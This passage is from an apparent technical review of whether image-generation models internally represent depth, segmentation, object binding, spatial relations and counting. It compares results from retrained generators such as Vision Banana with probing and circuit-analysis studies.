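If the model paints the bonnet slightly wrong, at 0.51, the program converts this to a distance of 4.3 metres. An equally large error on the shopfront gives 13.1 metres instead of 12. The code is deliberately more precise for nearby things, and half of its range covers the first 4.1 metres.

The usual depth score, δ1, is the share of pixels for which the predicted distance is within a factor of 1.25 of the true one:

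max(predicted / true, true / predicted) < 1.25

Any answer between 9.6 and 15 metres would count as correct for the shopfront, so both of the slips above would pass.

For segmentation, the instruction assigns a colour to each category, such as red for cars and blue for roads. The program then gives each pixel the category whose colour is nearest to the painted one. The standard score is based on intersection over union (IoU), which for a true region A and a predicted region B is

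IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If 100 pixels belong to the car, the model marks 80, and 72 are in both sets, the union has 108 pixels and the IoU is 72/108, or 0.67. (The Dice coefficient for the same regions is 0.80.) Mean IoU, or mIoU, averages the IoU over all categories, so a thin pole counts as much as a wide road. With 0.95 for road, 0.67 for car and 0.30 for pole, the mIoU would be 0.64. Papers often multiply these scores by 100.

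Distinguishing objects of the same kind requires a different instruction, because the number of objects isn't known in advance. Gabeur and colleagues asked the model to paint each object a different colour and let it choose the colours.

### From Marigold to Vision Banana

Ke and colleagues introduced an earlier model, Marigold, in 2024. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video Generation Models are General-Purpose Vision Learners*, describe it as a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on synthetic data to estimate depth from a single photograph. Marigold showed that an image generator could become a good depth estimator, but it specialised in one kind of task and predicted relative depth rather than distance in metres.

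Vision Banana does several vision tasks and is still an image generator. Gabeur and colleagues started from Nano Banana Pro, Google's proprietary image model, and kept training it on its original data mixed with a small proportion of vision tasks. The depth examples all came from computer-rendered scenes. None of the training data came from the benchmarks below.

| Task | Measure | Vision Banana | Best comparison |
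|---|---|---|---|
| Depth in metres, four datasets | δ1 (higher is better) | 0.929 | 0.918 (Depth Anything 3) |
| Surface orientation, four datasets | Average error in degrees (lower is better) | 18.9 | 19.6 (Lotus-2) |
| Categories in street scenes (Cityscapes) | mIoU (higher is better) | 69.9 | 65.2 (SAM 3) |
| Separate objects of a named kind (SA-Co/Gold) | cgF1 (higher is better) | 47.5 | 24.6 (OWLv2) |

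The segmentation comparisons exclude models trained on the benchmark being tested. A model trained on Cityscapes scored 84.2 on that benchmark, and SAM 3, trained on data from the same collection as SA-Co/Gold, scored 54.1 on SA-Co/Gold. The cgF1 score also depends on correctly judging whether the named object is present, and a separate language model made that judgment for Vision Banana.

Vision Banana's advantage in measuring depth is small and varies by dataset. It beat Depth Anything 3 on two of the four datasets and lost on the other two, and most of its overall lead came from one set of indoor scenes, where it scored 0.917 against 0.838. On nuScenes, a driving dataset outside those four, it scored only 0.643, while the specialised network UniK3D scored 0.840. However, Vision Banana worked without the information about the camera's lens that Depth Anything 3 used. For surface orientation,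 its closest rival was Lotus-2, which is also a retrained image generator, built on FLUX.

Vision Banana's ability to generate pictures barely changed after retraining. People preferred its pictures to Nano Banana Pro's 53.5% of the time for text prompts and 47.8% of the time for edits to an existing image.

Gabeur and colleagues take this as strong evidence that Nano Banana Pro "already possessed internal representations for visual understanding". In their view, the extra training only taught the model to present its answers in a format a program can decode.

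This inference is plausible, but the results don't establish it. Unchanged image generation shows that the new training did little damage, but a network can learn new abilities without losing old ones. Even a small proportion of a long training run can include a great many examples. Vision Banana estimates depth in existing photographs, so its scores don't show that Nano Banana Pro uses depth when it generates a picture.

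### What open models had to learn

Nano Banana Pro is proprietary, which makes it hard for outsiders to measure how much the retraining added. In November 2026, two groups published versions of the experiment on open models, and both called the result Open Vision Banana.

Jadon, Pariza and colleagues (2026), in *Open Vision Banana*, retrained the 4-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of FLUX.2 Klein, an open image model. They used 2.1 million training pairs for models trained without data from the benchmarks, and 3.8 million for models also trained on some of the benchmarks' training images. Training ran for 100,000 updates of 192 examples each, or about 19 million examples including repeats, which is much more than a brief adjustment to the model's output format.

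The 9-billion-parameter model without benchmark data scored 73.9 on Cityscapes, above Vision Banana's 69.9. Jadon and colleagues got this score by running the model 20 times on each photograph, assigning colours to categories differently each time, and taking a majority vote at every pixel. Single passes averaged 65.6, slightly above SAM 3 and below Vision Banana. Even with voting, the model was clearly weaker than Vision Banana at separating objects of the same kind, scoring 37.4 on SA-Co/Gold against 47.5.

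Its depth maps scored a δ1 of 97.4% on NYUv2, a set of indoor photographs, compared with 96.4% for the original Marigold. Both figures are for relative depth, where the scorer first adjusts the scale and offset of each prediction to fit the true distances, so they are not comparable with Vision Banana's scores for depth in metres.

Many of the segmentation errors had little to do with outlines. Jadon and colleagues took each connected region that the 9-billion-parameter model had painted and gave it the true category of most of its pixels. This raised a single-pass Cityscapes score from 65.4 to 85.9. The model often separated a bus from its surroundings but painted it in the colour for another category. Changing the colours and voting on the results corrected many of these errors. This should not have helped if the model had mistaken the bus for a truck, so at least the corrected errors came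 from matching a colour to the wrong category.

The corrected score was already 83.6 after 12,500 updates, when the ordinary score was 51.1. Over the rest of training, the outlines hardly improved while the choice of colours improved a lot. This fits the idea that FLUX.2 Klein could already separate regions and mainly had to learn the colour instructions. However, the first 12,500 updates used about 2.4 million examples, so the model could have learned to separate regions during that time. The correction can also inflate the score, because it uses the right answers and would not penalise a model for splitting a bus into several pieces.

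How much of the network had to change is also informative. In shorter runs on the larger model, Jadon and colleagues retrained either the whole transformer or only its last few blocks:

| Part retrained | Depth (δ1, %) | Surface orientation (average error, degrees) | Cityscapes (mIoU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 4 blocks | 85.3 | 35.2 | 4.5 |
| Last 12 blocks | 91.8 | 22.8 | 6.4 |
| Whole transformer | 95.1 | 18.9 | 26.0 |

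Retraining only the last four blocks gave fairly good depth estimates, so the earlier blocks must already have supplied much of the necessary information. Segmentation needed changes throughout, perhaps because the model has to match a list of words and colours to the picture, which also involves the early layers. The Cityscapes scores are low because these runs were short and concentrated on geometry. The smaller model showed a similar pattern. With LoRA, the small trainable correction that Du and colleagues used, it estimated depth and surface orientation as well as after full retraining, but its segmentation by category was about 12 points worse.

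However, retraining changed more than the output format. Jadon and colleagues froze the original and retrained models and compared their activations on matching points between two views of a scene, a task similar to one that El Banani and colleagues used. The score rose from 27.6 to 40.7 for the smaller model and from 25.6 to 30.5 for the larger one. Scores for a method that finds objects from the activations also rose, from 39.3 to 47.6 for the smaller model and from 52.5 to 56.3 for the larger one. So "unlocking" is at best a partial explanation for FLUX.2 Klein, because the training also made the model's internal description of scenes more useful.

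In *Open Vision Banana*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) froze the image generator in Qwen-Image-2.1 and trained only a LoRA correction, on about 1.1 million examples. Their final model did poorly on depth in metres, with a δ1 of 0.497 on NYUv2. But when they multiplied each depth map by a single number to correct its median distance, the score rose to 0.926.

For example, suppose a model places everything in the street 1.5 times too far away, with the bonnet at 6 metres and the shopfront at 18. This makes δ1 zero, but dividing the whole map by 1.5 makes every pixel correct. The Qwen model similarly got the layout of most rooms right but their overall scale wrong. The scale also varied with the starting noise, even for the same photograph. Combining ten runs of an earlier version raised its unadjusted δ1 from 0.348 to 0.516.

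The adjusted score was already 0.873 before the main training began, but Lin and colleagues had by then merged two earlier corrections into their starting model, one of which came from training that consisted mostly of depth examples. The score therefore doesn't establish that Qwen-Image represented the geometry before any tuning. The original, untuned model had an unadjusted δ1 of 0.072, which could reflect bad geometry, a wrong scale or just a failure to follow an unfamiliar colour code.

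Lin and colleagues also found that the tasks interfered with each other. Between 10,000 and 100,000 updates in one run, depth accuracy (unadjusted δ1 on NYUv2) rose from 0.111 to 0.485, while segmentation accuracy (mIoU on Cityscapes) fell from 0.362 to 0.293. This interference would be a little surprising if training only gave access to abilities that were already complete, though a single small correction may not have had the capacity for every output format.

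### What the models could do before retraining

It is more direct to give the base model the same task before retraining it. The best comparison uses ReasonSeg, a benchmark in which the model has to outline something that a query describes indirectly, such as the place where a pianist should sit. The score is the average intersection over union (IoU) across all queries. Some researchers first have a language model rewrite the query as a plain description of the object.

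In *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?*, Di, Wang and Xie (2026) tested untuned generators using prompts alone. The table combines their result for Nano Banana Pro with results from Jadon and colleagues and Gabeur and colleagues.

| Base model | Queries | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 Klein, 4 billion parameters | Original | 18.5 | 41.2 |
| FLUX.2 Klein, 4 billion parameters | Rewritten | 24.1 | 67.9 |
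| Nano Banana Pro | Original | 70.2 | – |
| Nano Banana Pro (as Vision Banana) | Rewritten | – | 79.3 |

Most of Nano Banana Pro's ability evidently predates Vision Banana, which supports Gabeur and colleagues' claim about their particular base model. The remaining 9 points may be partly due to the rewritten queries and to differences between the two groups' prompts. FLUX.2 Klein, by contrast, gained most of its score only after retraining. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because FLUX.2-dev has 32 billion parameters and scored just 21.8 in Di and colleagues' tests.

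A low score before retraining is hard to interpret, though. On a simpler outlining benchmark, GPT-Image-2 scored 24.6 when the prompt only asked it to segment the object, and 52.5 when the prompt also asked for the object to be white and everything else black. The same change to the prompt raised Seedream 5.0's score from 8.0 to 40.1, so the first scores greatly understated what both models could do. Similarly, FLUX.2-dev produced no usable depth maps when Di and colleagues asked for them, but Akarken and colleagues had read depth accurately from the activations of its predecessor, FLUX.1-dev.

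High scores raise a different problem: the base model may already have been trained on the task. In Di and colleagues' study, Qwen-Edit-2511 produced the best untuned depth maps, with an average error of 5.6% on NYUv2 after adjustment, against 12.3% for Nano Banana Pro. But Qwen's developers had included depth estimation in its instruction training. Google has not disclosed Nano Banana Pro's training data, so Di and colleagues could not rule out that it had similar training. If Nano Banana Pro was trained on many object masks, the ability to outline objects was "already there" before Vision Banana, but it need not have come from learning to generate pictures.

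Di and colleagues offer one argument against direct practice as the explanation. On manga drawings, Nano Banana Pro scored 55.9 for outlining objects, while the better of two systems built on SAM 3 scored 18.0. Masks for manga are probably rare in any training set, so the model probably had little direct practice at drawing them. But it may have learned to draw masks on photographs and then applied the skill to drawings. ReasonSeg also depends on understanding the query, which a language component inside the system may largely handle.

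The results for surface orientation were the opposite. Every untuned generator that Di and colleagues tested failed at it, and the maps from Nano Banana models looked plausible but were wrong. Vision Banana's average error on NYUv2 was 17.8 degrees. The extra training must therefore have taught Nano Banana Pro either the geometry itself or how to express it in the required colours, but the scores don't show which.

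### Already there, or quickly learned?

To separate the two explanations, researchers need to keep the retraining the same and vary the training that came before it. One control retrains a network that has the same architecture but starts with random weights. If that network learned the task just as well, the labelled examples alone would be enough to explain the result.

Wang and colleagues carried out this control on a video generator. Their model, GenCeption, is a retrained version of WAN 2.1, an open text-to-video model. It turns a video into depth maps or outlines in a single pass. The network learned almost nothing when it started from random weights, and it did better the more of WAN's trained layers they kept. Du and colleagues' control with a randomised Stable Diffusion had a similar result.

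These results show that the pretraining was essential. But a random network has no learned features, including those for edges, textures and familiar objects, so its failure doesn't show that the trained network represented depth specifically.

A stricter control uses a network trained on images or video in some other way. Wang and colleagues compared WAN with two such models. VideoMAE V2 learned by filling in hidden parts of videos, and V-JEPA learned by predicting features of the hidden parts instead of their pixels. The researchers retrained all three models on the same 7,500 synthetic videos of people and tested their depth estimates on three other datasets.

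| Pretrained model | Parameters (billions) | Average δ1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 0.6 | 52.2 |
| VideoMAE V2 | 0.6 | 62.0 |
| VideoMAE V2 | 1 | 66.9 |
| WAN 2.1 | 1.3 | 85.8 |
| WAN 2.1 | 14 | 90.7 |

The smaller WAN model beat the larger VideoMAE V2 model by 19 points. Size is unlikely to explain the gap, since VideoMAE V2 gained only 5 points by going from 0.6 to 1 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues suggest that the advantage comes from learning to generate. That is possible, but the models were also trained on different collections of video, and a network that already produces pictures is well suited to tasks whose output is a picture.

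GenCeption also needed far fewer labelled examples than VGGT-Ω, a specialised network. With three more synthetic datasets added, the 14-billion-parameter version of GenCeption reached an average δ1 of 93.8% after training on about 1.2 million frames, while VGGT-Ω reached 95.2% with roughly 600 million. The videos that Wang and colleagues made for training showed only people, but GenCeption also produced detailed maps for animals, down to a cat's whiskers. Its knowledge of a cat's shape most likely came from the original video training.

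This is the best evidence here that generative training prepares a network to estimate depth, but it comes from video. When a camera moves, nearby things shift across the frame faster than distant ones, so a model can predict video better by encoding distance. Image generators train on separate photographs, which lack this motion cue.

For image generators, small readouts remain better evidence than high benchmark scores. Chen and colleagues' linear probe was too small to learn much about depth on its own, and Du and colleagues needed only a few hundred labelled images. Vision Banana is far more accurate than either, but its training also gave it far more opportunity to learn. A decisive experiment would train copies of one network on the same photographs, some to generate them and others to do something else, such as match them to captions. It would then retrain every copy on increasing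 numbers of labelled depth maps, starting with a few hundred. If the generators were much more accurate than the other copies after those first few hundred, it would be reasonable to conclude that learning to generate had already taught them most of what they needed to measure depth.

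## Do image models represent whole objects and the relations between them?

A model can mark every dog pixel in a picture without representing any particular dog. If two dogs sit side by side, a map of categories may show them as a single region labelled "dog". A model that represents whole objects must also encode which legs belong to which dog. If a lamp post hides the middle of one dog, the model has to connect that dog's head to its hindquarters across the gap. And if the prompt gives one dog a red collar and the other a blue one, the model has to put the right collar on each dog.

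Vision Banana could paint neighbouring objects of the same kind in different colours, but only after retraining on vision tasks. To find out whether ordinary generators already separate such objects, we would need to examine their activations.

### Finding objects in self-attention

Self-attention passes information between positions in the picture, so it is a natural place to look for whole objects. In *Diffuse, Attend, and Segment*, Tian, Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) used it to outline the contents of photographs without labels or further training. Their method, DiffSeg, passes a photograph through Stable Diffusion 1.4 once, with no prompt and with the step number set as if generation were mostly complete.

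Each of the 16 self-attention layers then supplies a map for every position, showing where that position takes its information from. The values in a map add up to 1. DiffSeg enlarges the maps to the same size, averages them across layers, and measures the distance between two maps p and q with a symmetric form of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

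D(p, q) = ½ Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Suppose a picture has only three regions: a car's bonnet, its door and a shopfront. The bonnet's map is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the door's is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the shopfront's is (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). The bonnet's map is a distance of 0.04 from the door's and 1.46 from the shopfront's. In its main test, DiffSeg merged maps that were closer than 1.1, so it would group the bonnet with the door and keep the shopfront separate. DiffSeg starts from a grid of 256 positions, repeats the merging, and finally assigns each pixel to the merged map with the highest value there.

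On COCO-Stuff-27, a set of photographs with 27 broad categories, DiffSeg got 72.5% of pixels right and had a mean IoU of 43.6. The best earlier method that needed no training on the target photographs got 46.1% and 26.3. DiffSeg's regions have no names, so the scoring pairs each one with the true region it matches best. The method also works on a network that doesn't generate images. When Tian and colleagues applied it to DINO, they got a mean IoU of 39.1 with smaller attention maps.

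A method can merge two dogs into one segment without lowering its score on COCO-Stuff-27, because both dogs belong to the same category. Tian and colleagues say that the attention maps tend to follow "object groups", and one of their examples groups two people together. DiffSeg is good evidence that Stable Diffusion separates different kinds of thing, but not that it separates individual things of the same kind.

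*TRACE* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that boundaries between individual objects do appear in self-attention, but only over a narrow range of noise levels. (TRACE is unrelated to TRACER, the network that supplied Chen and colleagues' foreground labels.) The researchers add increasing amounts of noise to a photograph and find the level at which the self-attention maps change most. At that level, they compare the maps of each pixel's left and right neighbours, and those of the neighbours above and below it. The maps nearly agree when both neighbours are inside the same dog, but differ sharply when the neighbours are on opposite sides of the edge between two dogs.

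Jo and colleagues report that the maps show noise at first during generation, then individual objects, and then categories. DiffSeg used a fixed setting near the end of that sequence, which may be one reason it merged the two people.

Jo and colleagues took these edges from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and used them to correct masks from existing methods that learn without labels. They measured average precision, a score out of 100 that requires a separate mask for each object. On COCO photographs, the correction raised the score from 3.0 to 7.9 for a method called MaskCut and from 8.9 to 13.1 for a stronger one called CutLER. A rival correction that used estimated depth to split objects reached only 10.9. These scores are low, and the final edges came from a decoder they trained to clean up the raw ones. But they trained it without human-drawn outlines, so the information that separates one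 dog from the next must have come largely from the generator.

### Completing what is hidden

Finding the edge between two dogs doesn't help a model connect the two visible halves of a dog behind a lamp post. *pix2gestalt* (Ozguroglu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned a diffusion model to complete partly hidden objects. The model receives a photograph and a mask of an object's visible part, and generates a picture of only that object, with its hidden parts filled in.

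Training this model requires pictures of the same object both whole and partly hidden. Ozguroglu and colleagues used SAM to find objects in photographs and MiDaS to select those nearer to the camera than their neighbours, because these were probably unobstructed. They then pasted another object over part of each one, producing 837,000 training pairs in which they knew what the covered part looked like.

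They tested the model on photographs in which people had drawn the full outlines of partly hidden objects. The scores are mean IoU.

| Method | Amodal COCO | Amodal Berkeley |
|---|---|---|
| SAM, which outlines only the visible part | 67.2 | 65.3 |
| Stable Diffusion XL inpainting, not retrained for this task | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| PCNet-Sup, trained on Amodal COCO | 82.5 | – |
| pix2gestalt | 82.9 | 80.8 |

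An inpainting model fills in erased areas of a picture. When Stable Diffusion XL was given an image with everything erased except the visible part of a partly hidden object, it closed 9 points of the 16-point gap between SAM and pix2gestalt on Amodal COCO. A generator evidently encodes a good deal about complete shapes before it is trained on hidden objects. Ozguroglu and colleagues emphasise the remaining gap, arguing that large-scale training is not enough and that the representations of pretrained diffusion models "do not explicitly encode the grouping of objects". The inpainting model often added things that did not belong, such as a person in front of a bus.

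Neither score directly tests binding, the ability to work out which pieces belong to the same object. The mask already marks every visible piece of the object, so the model only has to fill the gap.

Ozguroglu and colleagues also asked CLIP to name objects in photographs where something in front of the object splits it into disconnected pieces. CLIP named 26.0% of the objects correctly when given the whole photograph, 21.1% when given only the visible pieces, and 31.2% when given pix2gestalt's completion. The completions therefore joined the pieces into something more recognisable, though CLIP still named most of the objects wrongly. In one failure, pix2gestalt completed a car so that it faced the wrong way.

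Zhan and colleagues' occlusion question tests binding more directly, since the input to Stable Diffusion doesn't indicate which pieces go together. However, they did not separate pairs of the same category from other pairs, so a classifier can do fairly well by detecting that both pieces look like parts of a sofa.

### Binding in recognition models

The most detailed binding experiments used vision transformers trained for recognition and other image-analysis tasks, not for image generation. These models divide a picture into a grid of patches and compute activations for each one. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict from the activations of two patches whether both belong to the same object.

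A linear probe is poorly suited to this question. It gives each patch a score and adds the two scores together. If patches from the first dog score high and patches from the second score low, then a pair from the first dog gets a high total and a pair from the second gets a low one, although both pairs match. Li and colleagues' best probe multiplies the activations instead:

P(same object) = σ(xᵀ W₁ᵀ W₂ y + b)

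The narrow matrices W₁ and W₂ select a few directions in the activations, b is a constant, and σ converts the result to a probability. The product can be high for any two patches that match in those directions, even if they come from different dogs.

| Model | How it learns | Best accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | Matches different views of an image | 90.2 |
| Supervised transformer | Predicts image labels | 84.2 |
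| CLIP | Matches images with captions | 82.9 |
| MAE | Reconstructs hidden patches | 76.3 |
| Always answering "different" | – | 72.6 |

In DINOv2, the probe also did better than one that assigned each patch to a category and then compared the categories, so the activations encode more than categories such as "dog" or "sofa". In a picture of overlapping deer, the probe distinguished the animals and connected separate visible regions of the same deer. When Li and colleagues removed this signal from the activations, the model did worse on later tasks and on its own training objective, so it uses this information.

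Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, showed that the high accuracy for DINOv2 is somewhat misleading. Most pairs of patches that share an object lie near each other, which means that a probe could do well simply by answering "same" for neighbours. Singal measured how the probability of a "same object" answer changes with the distance d between two patches that really do share an object, and fitted the curve

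P(same | d) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c

For DINOv3 on COCO photographs, λ was about 5.5 patches, so the part of the signal that depends on distance shrinks to 37% of its value with each additional 5.5 patches between the pair. The average probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart. On another dataset, the probe recognised 97.5% of same-object pairs in objects covering 2 to 4 patches, but 61.6% in objects covering 64 or more.

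The part of the signal that doesn't fade, the constant c of about 0.43, seems to reflect category. The probes were 12 to 13 percentage points worse at telling apart two objects of the same category than two of different categories, even after Singal matched the pairs for distance or size. The gap was only 5 or 6 points for a simple measure of how similar the activations were. So if two dogs sit side by side, the signal partly reflects nearness and partly reflects the category "dog", and neither is enough to identify which dog a leg belongs to.

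When Singal matched objects for size, occlusion made no clear difference. This is mild evidence that image models represent whole objects, though an occluding object often covers the edge of the one behind it without dividing it into separate visible parts.

### What MAE suggests about generators

Of these models, MAE is trained most like an image generator, because it has to fill in missing parts of an image. Yet its binding signal was barely above the baseline in Li and colleagues' test. In Singal's test, its area under the ROC curve was 0.54, compared with 0.85 for CLIP and 0.5 for guessing.

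MAE is trained to predict missing pixels, but this training did not give it an easily readable signal for objects. This suggests that a network can fill in much of a picture from nearby shapes and textures without marking which patches belong together. That weakens the argument that a generator must represent whole objects because it draws them.

However, the result may not carry over to diffusion models. Singal tested one layer of MAE with one kind of probe, and a signal may exist in other layers or in a form that the probe misses. *gen2seg* (2025) fine-tuned MAE and Stable Diffusion 2 to separate individual objects, and concluded that generative models can learn to do this in a way that generalises. The fine-tuning may have used features that a small probe misses or created new ones.

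Diffusion models also differ from MAE in that they learn from captions and have to work at every noise level. These differences may matter, since after the same retraining, the video generator WAN estimated depth far better than VideoMAE V2, which like MAE had learned by filling in hidden parts. If Jo and colleagues are right that the edges of individual objects appear only briefly, a probe at the wrong noise level would miss them. The obvious test is to run Li and colleagues' probe on Stable Diffusion 3.5 or FLUX at many noise levels, using pairs of same-category objects at matched distances.

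### How "above" reaches the picture

A model also has to arrange objects as the prompt describes. In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) traced how this happens in small models they trained from scratch. Each picture showed two shapes on a grey background, and each prompt gave one of eight relations, as in "red square above and to the left of blue circle".

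In one version, each word had a fixed random vector, combined with information about its place in the sentence. The transformer therefore had to learn the meanings of the relation words itself. It did so with two cross-attention heads (units that each compute their own connections between words and parts of the image).

The first head works from the very first denoising step, before the picture contains anything. It compares the vector eₚ for each position p on the canvas with the vector r for the relation word:

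score(p, r) = (W_q eₚ) · (W_k r)

For "above", the scores are highest at the top of the canvas and decline smoothly towards the bottom. The scores for "below and to the right" are the sum of those for "below" and "right". The head then adds a tag to the activations at high-scoring positions to mark where the first object should go.

The second head, two layers later, is most active between steps 4 and 8 of 14. It connects the tagged positions to the first object's shape word, "square", and passes that word's features to them. The square then forms at those positions as the model removes the noise.

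Wang and colleagues confirmed each head's role by cutting its connections to particular words. Cutting the first head's connection to the relation words reduced the share of correct arrangements from 67% to 33%. Cutting the second head's connection to the object words reduced the share of correct shapes from 90% to 76%. Similar cuts to other heads made little difference. They also fed the second head the first head's output and the position vectors, but nothing else from the picture. This was enough to make the tagged positions connect to "square".

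This circuit handles positions on a flat canvas, where "above" means nearer the top edge. The model could not learn from these pictures that one object can be above or behind another in three-dimensional space.

Larger image models use a pretrained text encoder, and this changes the mechanism. When Wang and colleagues used T5, a common choice, the transformer learned to take the relation from the second shape word ("circle" in the example). This works because T5 mixes information from the whole sentence into each word's vector. Hiding the relation words had little effect. Subtracting the vector for "lower left" from the second shape word's vector and adding three times the vector for "lower right" moved the objects to match, without changing their shapes or colours.

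The T5 version is also fragile. Adding "the" before the second object reduced the share of pictures with the correct arrangement from 81% to 50%, although the share with the right colour on each shape rose from 82% to 89%. With random word vectors, the same change left the arrangement about as accurate as before (84% and 86%). The T5 model could still draw both objects correctly, but the extra word had altered the vector from which it took their positions, so the error was clearly in how it processed the prompt.

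It is uncertain how closely larger models follow either pattern. In PixArt-Sigma, a pretrained model with a similar design, Wang and colleagues found a few heads strongly linked to spatial arrangement. They also found that both the relation word and the object words carried information about the relation. But the model arranged objects poorly, and only 8 of the 30 object pairs they tried gave usable results.

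### Steering left and right in FLUX

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) traced similar connections in FLUX.1-schnell, a full-sized model that generates a picture in four steps. Its early layers process text and image in separate streams that exchange information through attention. Mazur and colleagues trained small networks to imitate parts of these layers using features that are mostly inactive, which makes each active feature easier to interpret. They then calculated how much earlier features contributed to a later one.

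For the prompt "a red house on the left and a blue car on the right", the text feature for "left" contributed to the image feature for red. When the two objects swapped places in the prompt, the feature for "right" contributed instead. So the model had connected each location with the correct object.

Mazur and colleagues then strengthened the feature for "right" and weakened the one for "left", using 16 prompts and 5 starting noises for each. This put the red object in the right half of the picture in 85% of generations. Weakening "left" alone at the same strength did so in only 39%. The reverse change preserved the composition in 97.5% of cases, as expected, because the object was already on the left. However, the method works only within a narrow range of strengths. Tripling the strength degraded 59 of the 80 pictures beyond recognition.

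They did not find any clearly interpretable spatial features in the image stream. This may be because the image stream does not need a feature meaning "left", since it can represent a house on the left by having house features active at positions on the left. The search also covered only the first 16 of the model's 57 blocks, so spatial features may exist in later blocks. The experiment shows how FLUX uses the words "left" and "right", but it does not show whether FLUX represents the house and the car as objects in a common space.

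The timing is consistent with the results from the small models. Mazur and colleagues found that text features accounted for 89.9% of the contributions they traced at the first step and 5.4% at the last. Suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of pictures, but suppressing them during the last two steps never removed it.

### Colours on the wrong object

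When an image model draws a red cup instead of a blue one, it may have encoded the prompt incorrectly, encoded it correctly but failed to keep the colour linked to the right object, or followed a strong pattern in its training data. Mazur and colleagues' interventions help to distinguish these cases.

For "a red apple and a blue cup", they found that text features for red made a small contribution to the image feature for blue. When they strengthened those red features across 16 similar prompts, the blue object turned red in 25% of generations and the surroundings turned red in 62.5%. So a colour can leak to the wrong place even when both colour words have the right features. Because the boost was artificial, the experiment doesn't show how often this causes ordinary errors.

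Prompts such as "a white stop sign" go wrong for another reason. Text features for objects that are usually red contributed to the image feature for red and outweighed the request for white. On eight prompts with unusual colours, FLUX used the requested colour 36.2% of the time. Suppressing the red image feature and three of the contributing text features raised this to 82.1%, but destroyed the object in 13.8% of pictures. FLUX can evidently draw a white stop sign, so its usual failure is not due to a missing representation of the object.

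An image model can represent a negation in the prompt and still usually draw the negated object. For prompts such as "a room without a cat", the text stream had active features for emptiness, yet the cat was absent from only 8.75% of pictures. Strengthening those features raised this to 12.5%, while suppressing the features for "cat" removed the cat every time.

Newer models make fewer colour errors on simple prompts. GenEval is a standard benchmark of 553 such prompts, and in its test of attribute binding, as *UniEvo-VL* (2026) explains, each colour has to be on the correct object and not merely somewhere in the picture. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) reports these scores, where 1 is perfect:

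| Model | Counting | Single colours | Position | Colours on the right objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Nucleus-Image | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.71 |

The true success rates are probably higher, because GenEval's automatic judge makes many mistakes. *EPIC* (2026) had GPT-5.5 recheck pictures from its own system that the judge had rejected, and GPT-5.5 accepted 75 of the 90 rejected for colour and 35 of the 41 rejected for counting. In one case, the judge had counted only two apples in a picture that showed three, as requested.

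### Counting

GenEval's counting prompts stop at four objects, and larger numbers remain difficult. *Same Layout, Different Count* (2026) had people count the objects in Qwen-Image's pictures for requests of 12 to 30. Only 21% of the pictures had exactly the requested number, though larger number words tended to produce more objects. In about a third of the pictures, the objects formed a complete grid with equal rows. The count was exactly right in 37% of these grids, compared with 13% of the other pictures.

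Part of the problem is how models encode the numbers in a prompt. When prompts asked for five objects, Mazur and colleagues found that several number features were active in the text stream, including those for two, three, four, six, seven and eight. FLUX drew 5.31 objects on average. Strengthening the "three" features lowered the average to 4.33, and strengthening the "seven" features raised it to 8.05. But strengthening the "five" features raised it to 6.44, further from the correct number. The features seem to encode more or fewer rather than exact numbers. Mazur and colleagues also found a feature in the image stream that was about equally active for three and five apples, but only a fifth as active for one.

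Objects may also merge as the model draws them, even if it has read the number correctly. Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues (2026), in *NumBench*, described this with a simple model. Suppose a picture has room for M distinguishable objects and the generator puts each of n objects in one of those places at random. Two objects in the same place merge into one. The expected number of objects lost is then roughly

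n(n − 1) / 2M

If a generator places objects at random in an image with room for 200, it loses about 0.2 objects on average to collisions when asked for 10, and nearly 6 when asked for 50. The loss grows about 25 times when the number of objects grows five times, because any two objects can collide. A generator that puts each object in an unused place loses none, so regular layouts should help.

Wadhwa and colleagues asked nine systems for up to 100 objects and scored each picture by how close an automatic count came to the number requested, with 1 for an exact match. FLUX.2-dev scored 0.56 on prompts for 1–25 objects of one kind, but 0.08 on prompts for 76–100. Across the systems, prompts that asked for a grid averaged 0.45, compared with 0.32 for random layouts and 0.31 for natural scenes. The collision model predicts this advantage for grids, but a grid may also make objects easier for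 the automatic counter to find. People often disagreed about the count when there were more than 50 objects. Collisions also cannot explain why FLUX drew slightly too many objects when asked for five.

Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2026), in *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, argue that these errors come from the architecture. Attention processes all positions in parallel using continuous values, so it has no explicit procedure for counting objects one by one. They also argue that the requirements in a prompt interfere with each other. If a model handled a number, a relation and a negation correctly 70% of the time each, with independent errors, it would get all three right 34% of the time. In their illustration, interference reduces this to about 20%. They conclude that scaling up current designs will not solve the problem.

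Vatsa and colleagues' conclusion looks too strong for spatial relations. The small transformers Wang and colleagues trained use ordinary attention and put two shapes in the right arrangement more than 80% of the time. On GenEval's position test, FLUX.1-dev scored 0.22 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large scored 0.34, well below the 0.85 that *Nucleus-Image* reports for its own model. Vatsa and colleagues have a better case on counting. None of the systems Wadhwa and colleagues tested did well with more than 50 objects, not even two methods designed to control the number of objects or keep them apart.

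## Is the geometry correct, and does it hold from another viewpoint?

An image model could encode depth, put every object where the prompt specifies, and still draw a street that no camera could have photographed. The usual depth scores would not reveal this, because they often count an estimate as correct if it is within 25% of the true distance, whereas straight edges and shadows in a photograph follow exact rules. Some researchers have therefore checked finished pictures against those rules. A picture that passed would have correct geometry from only one viewpoint, so others have tested what happens when the camera moves.

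### How a camera flattens a scene

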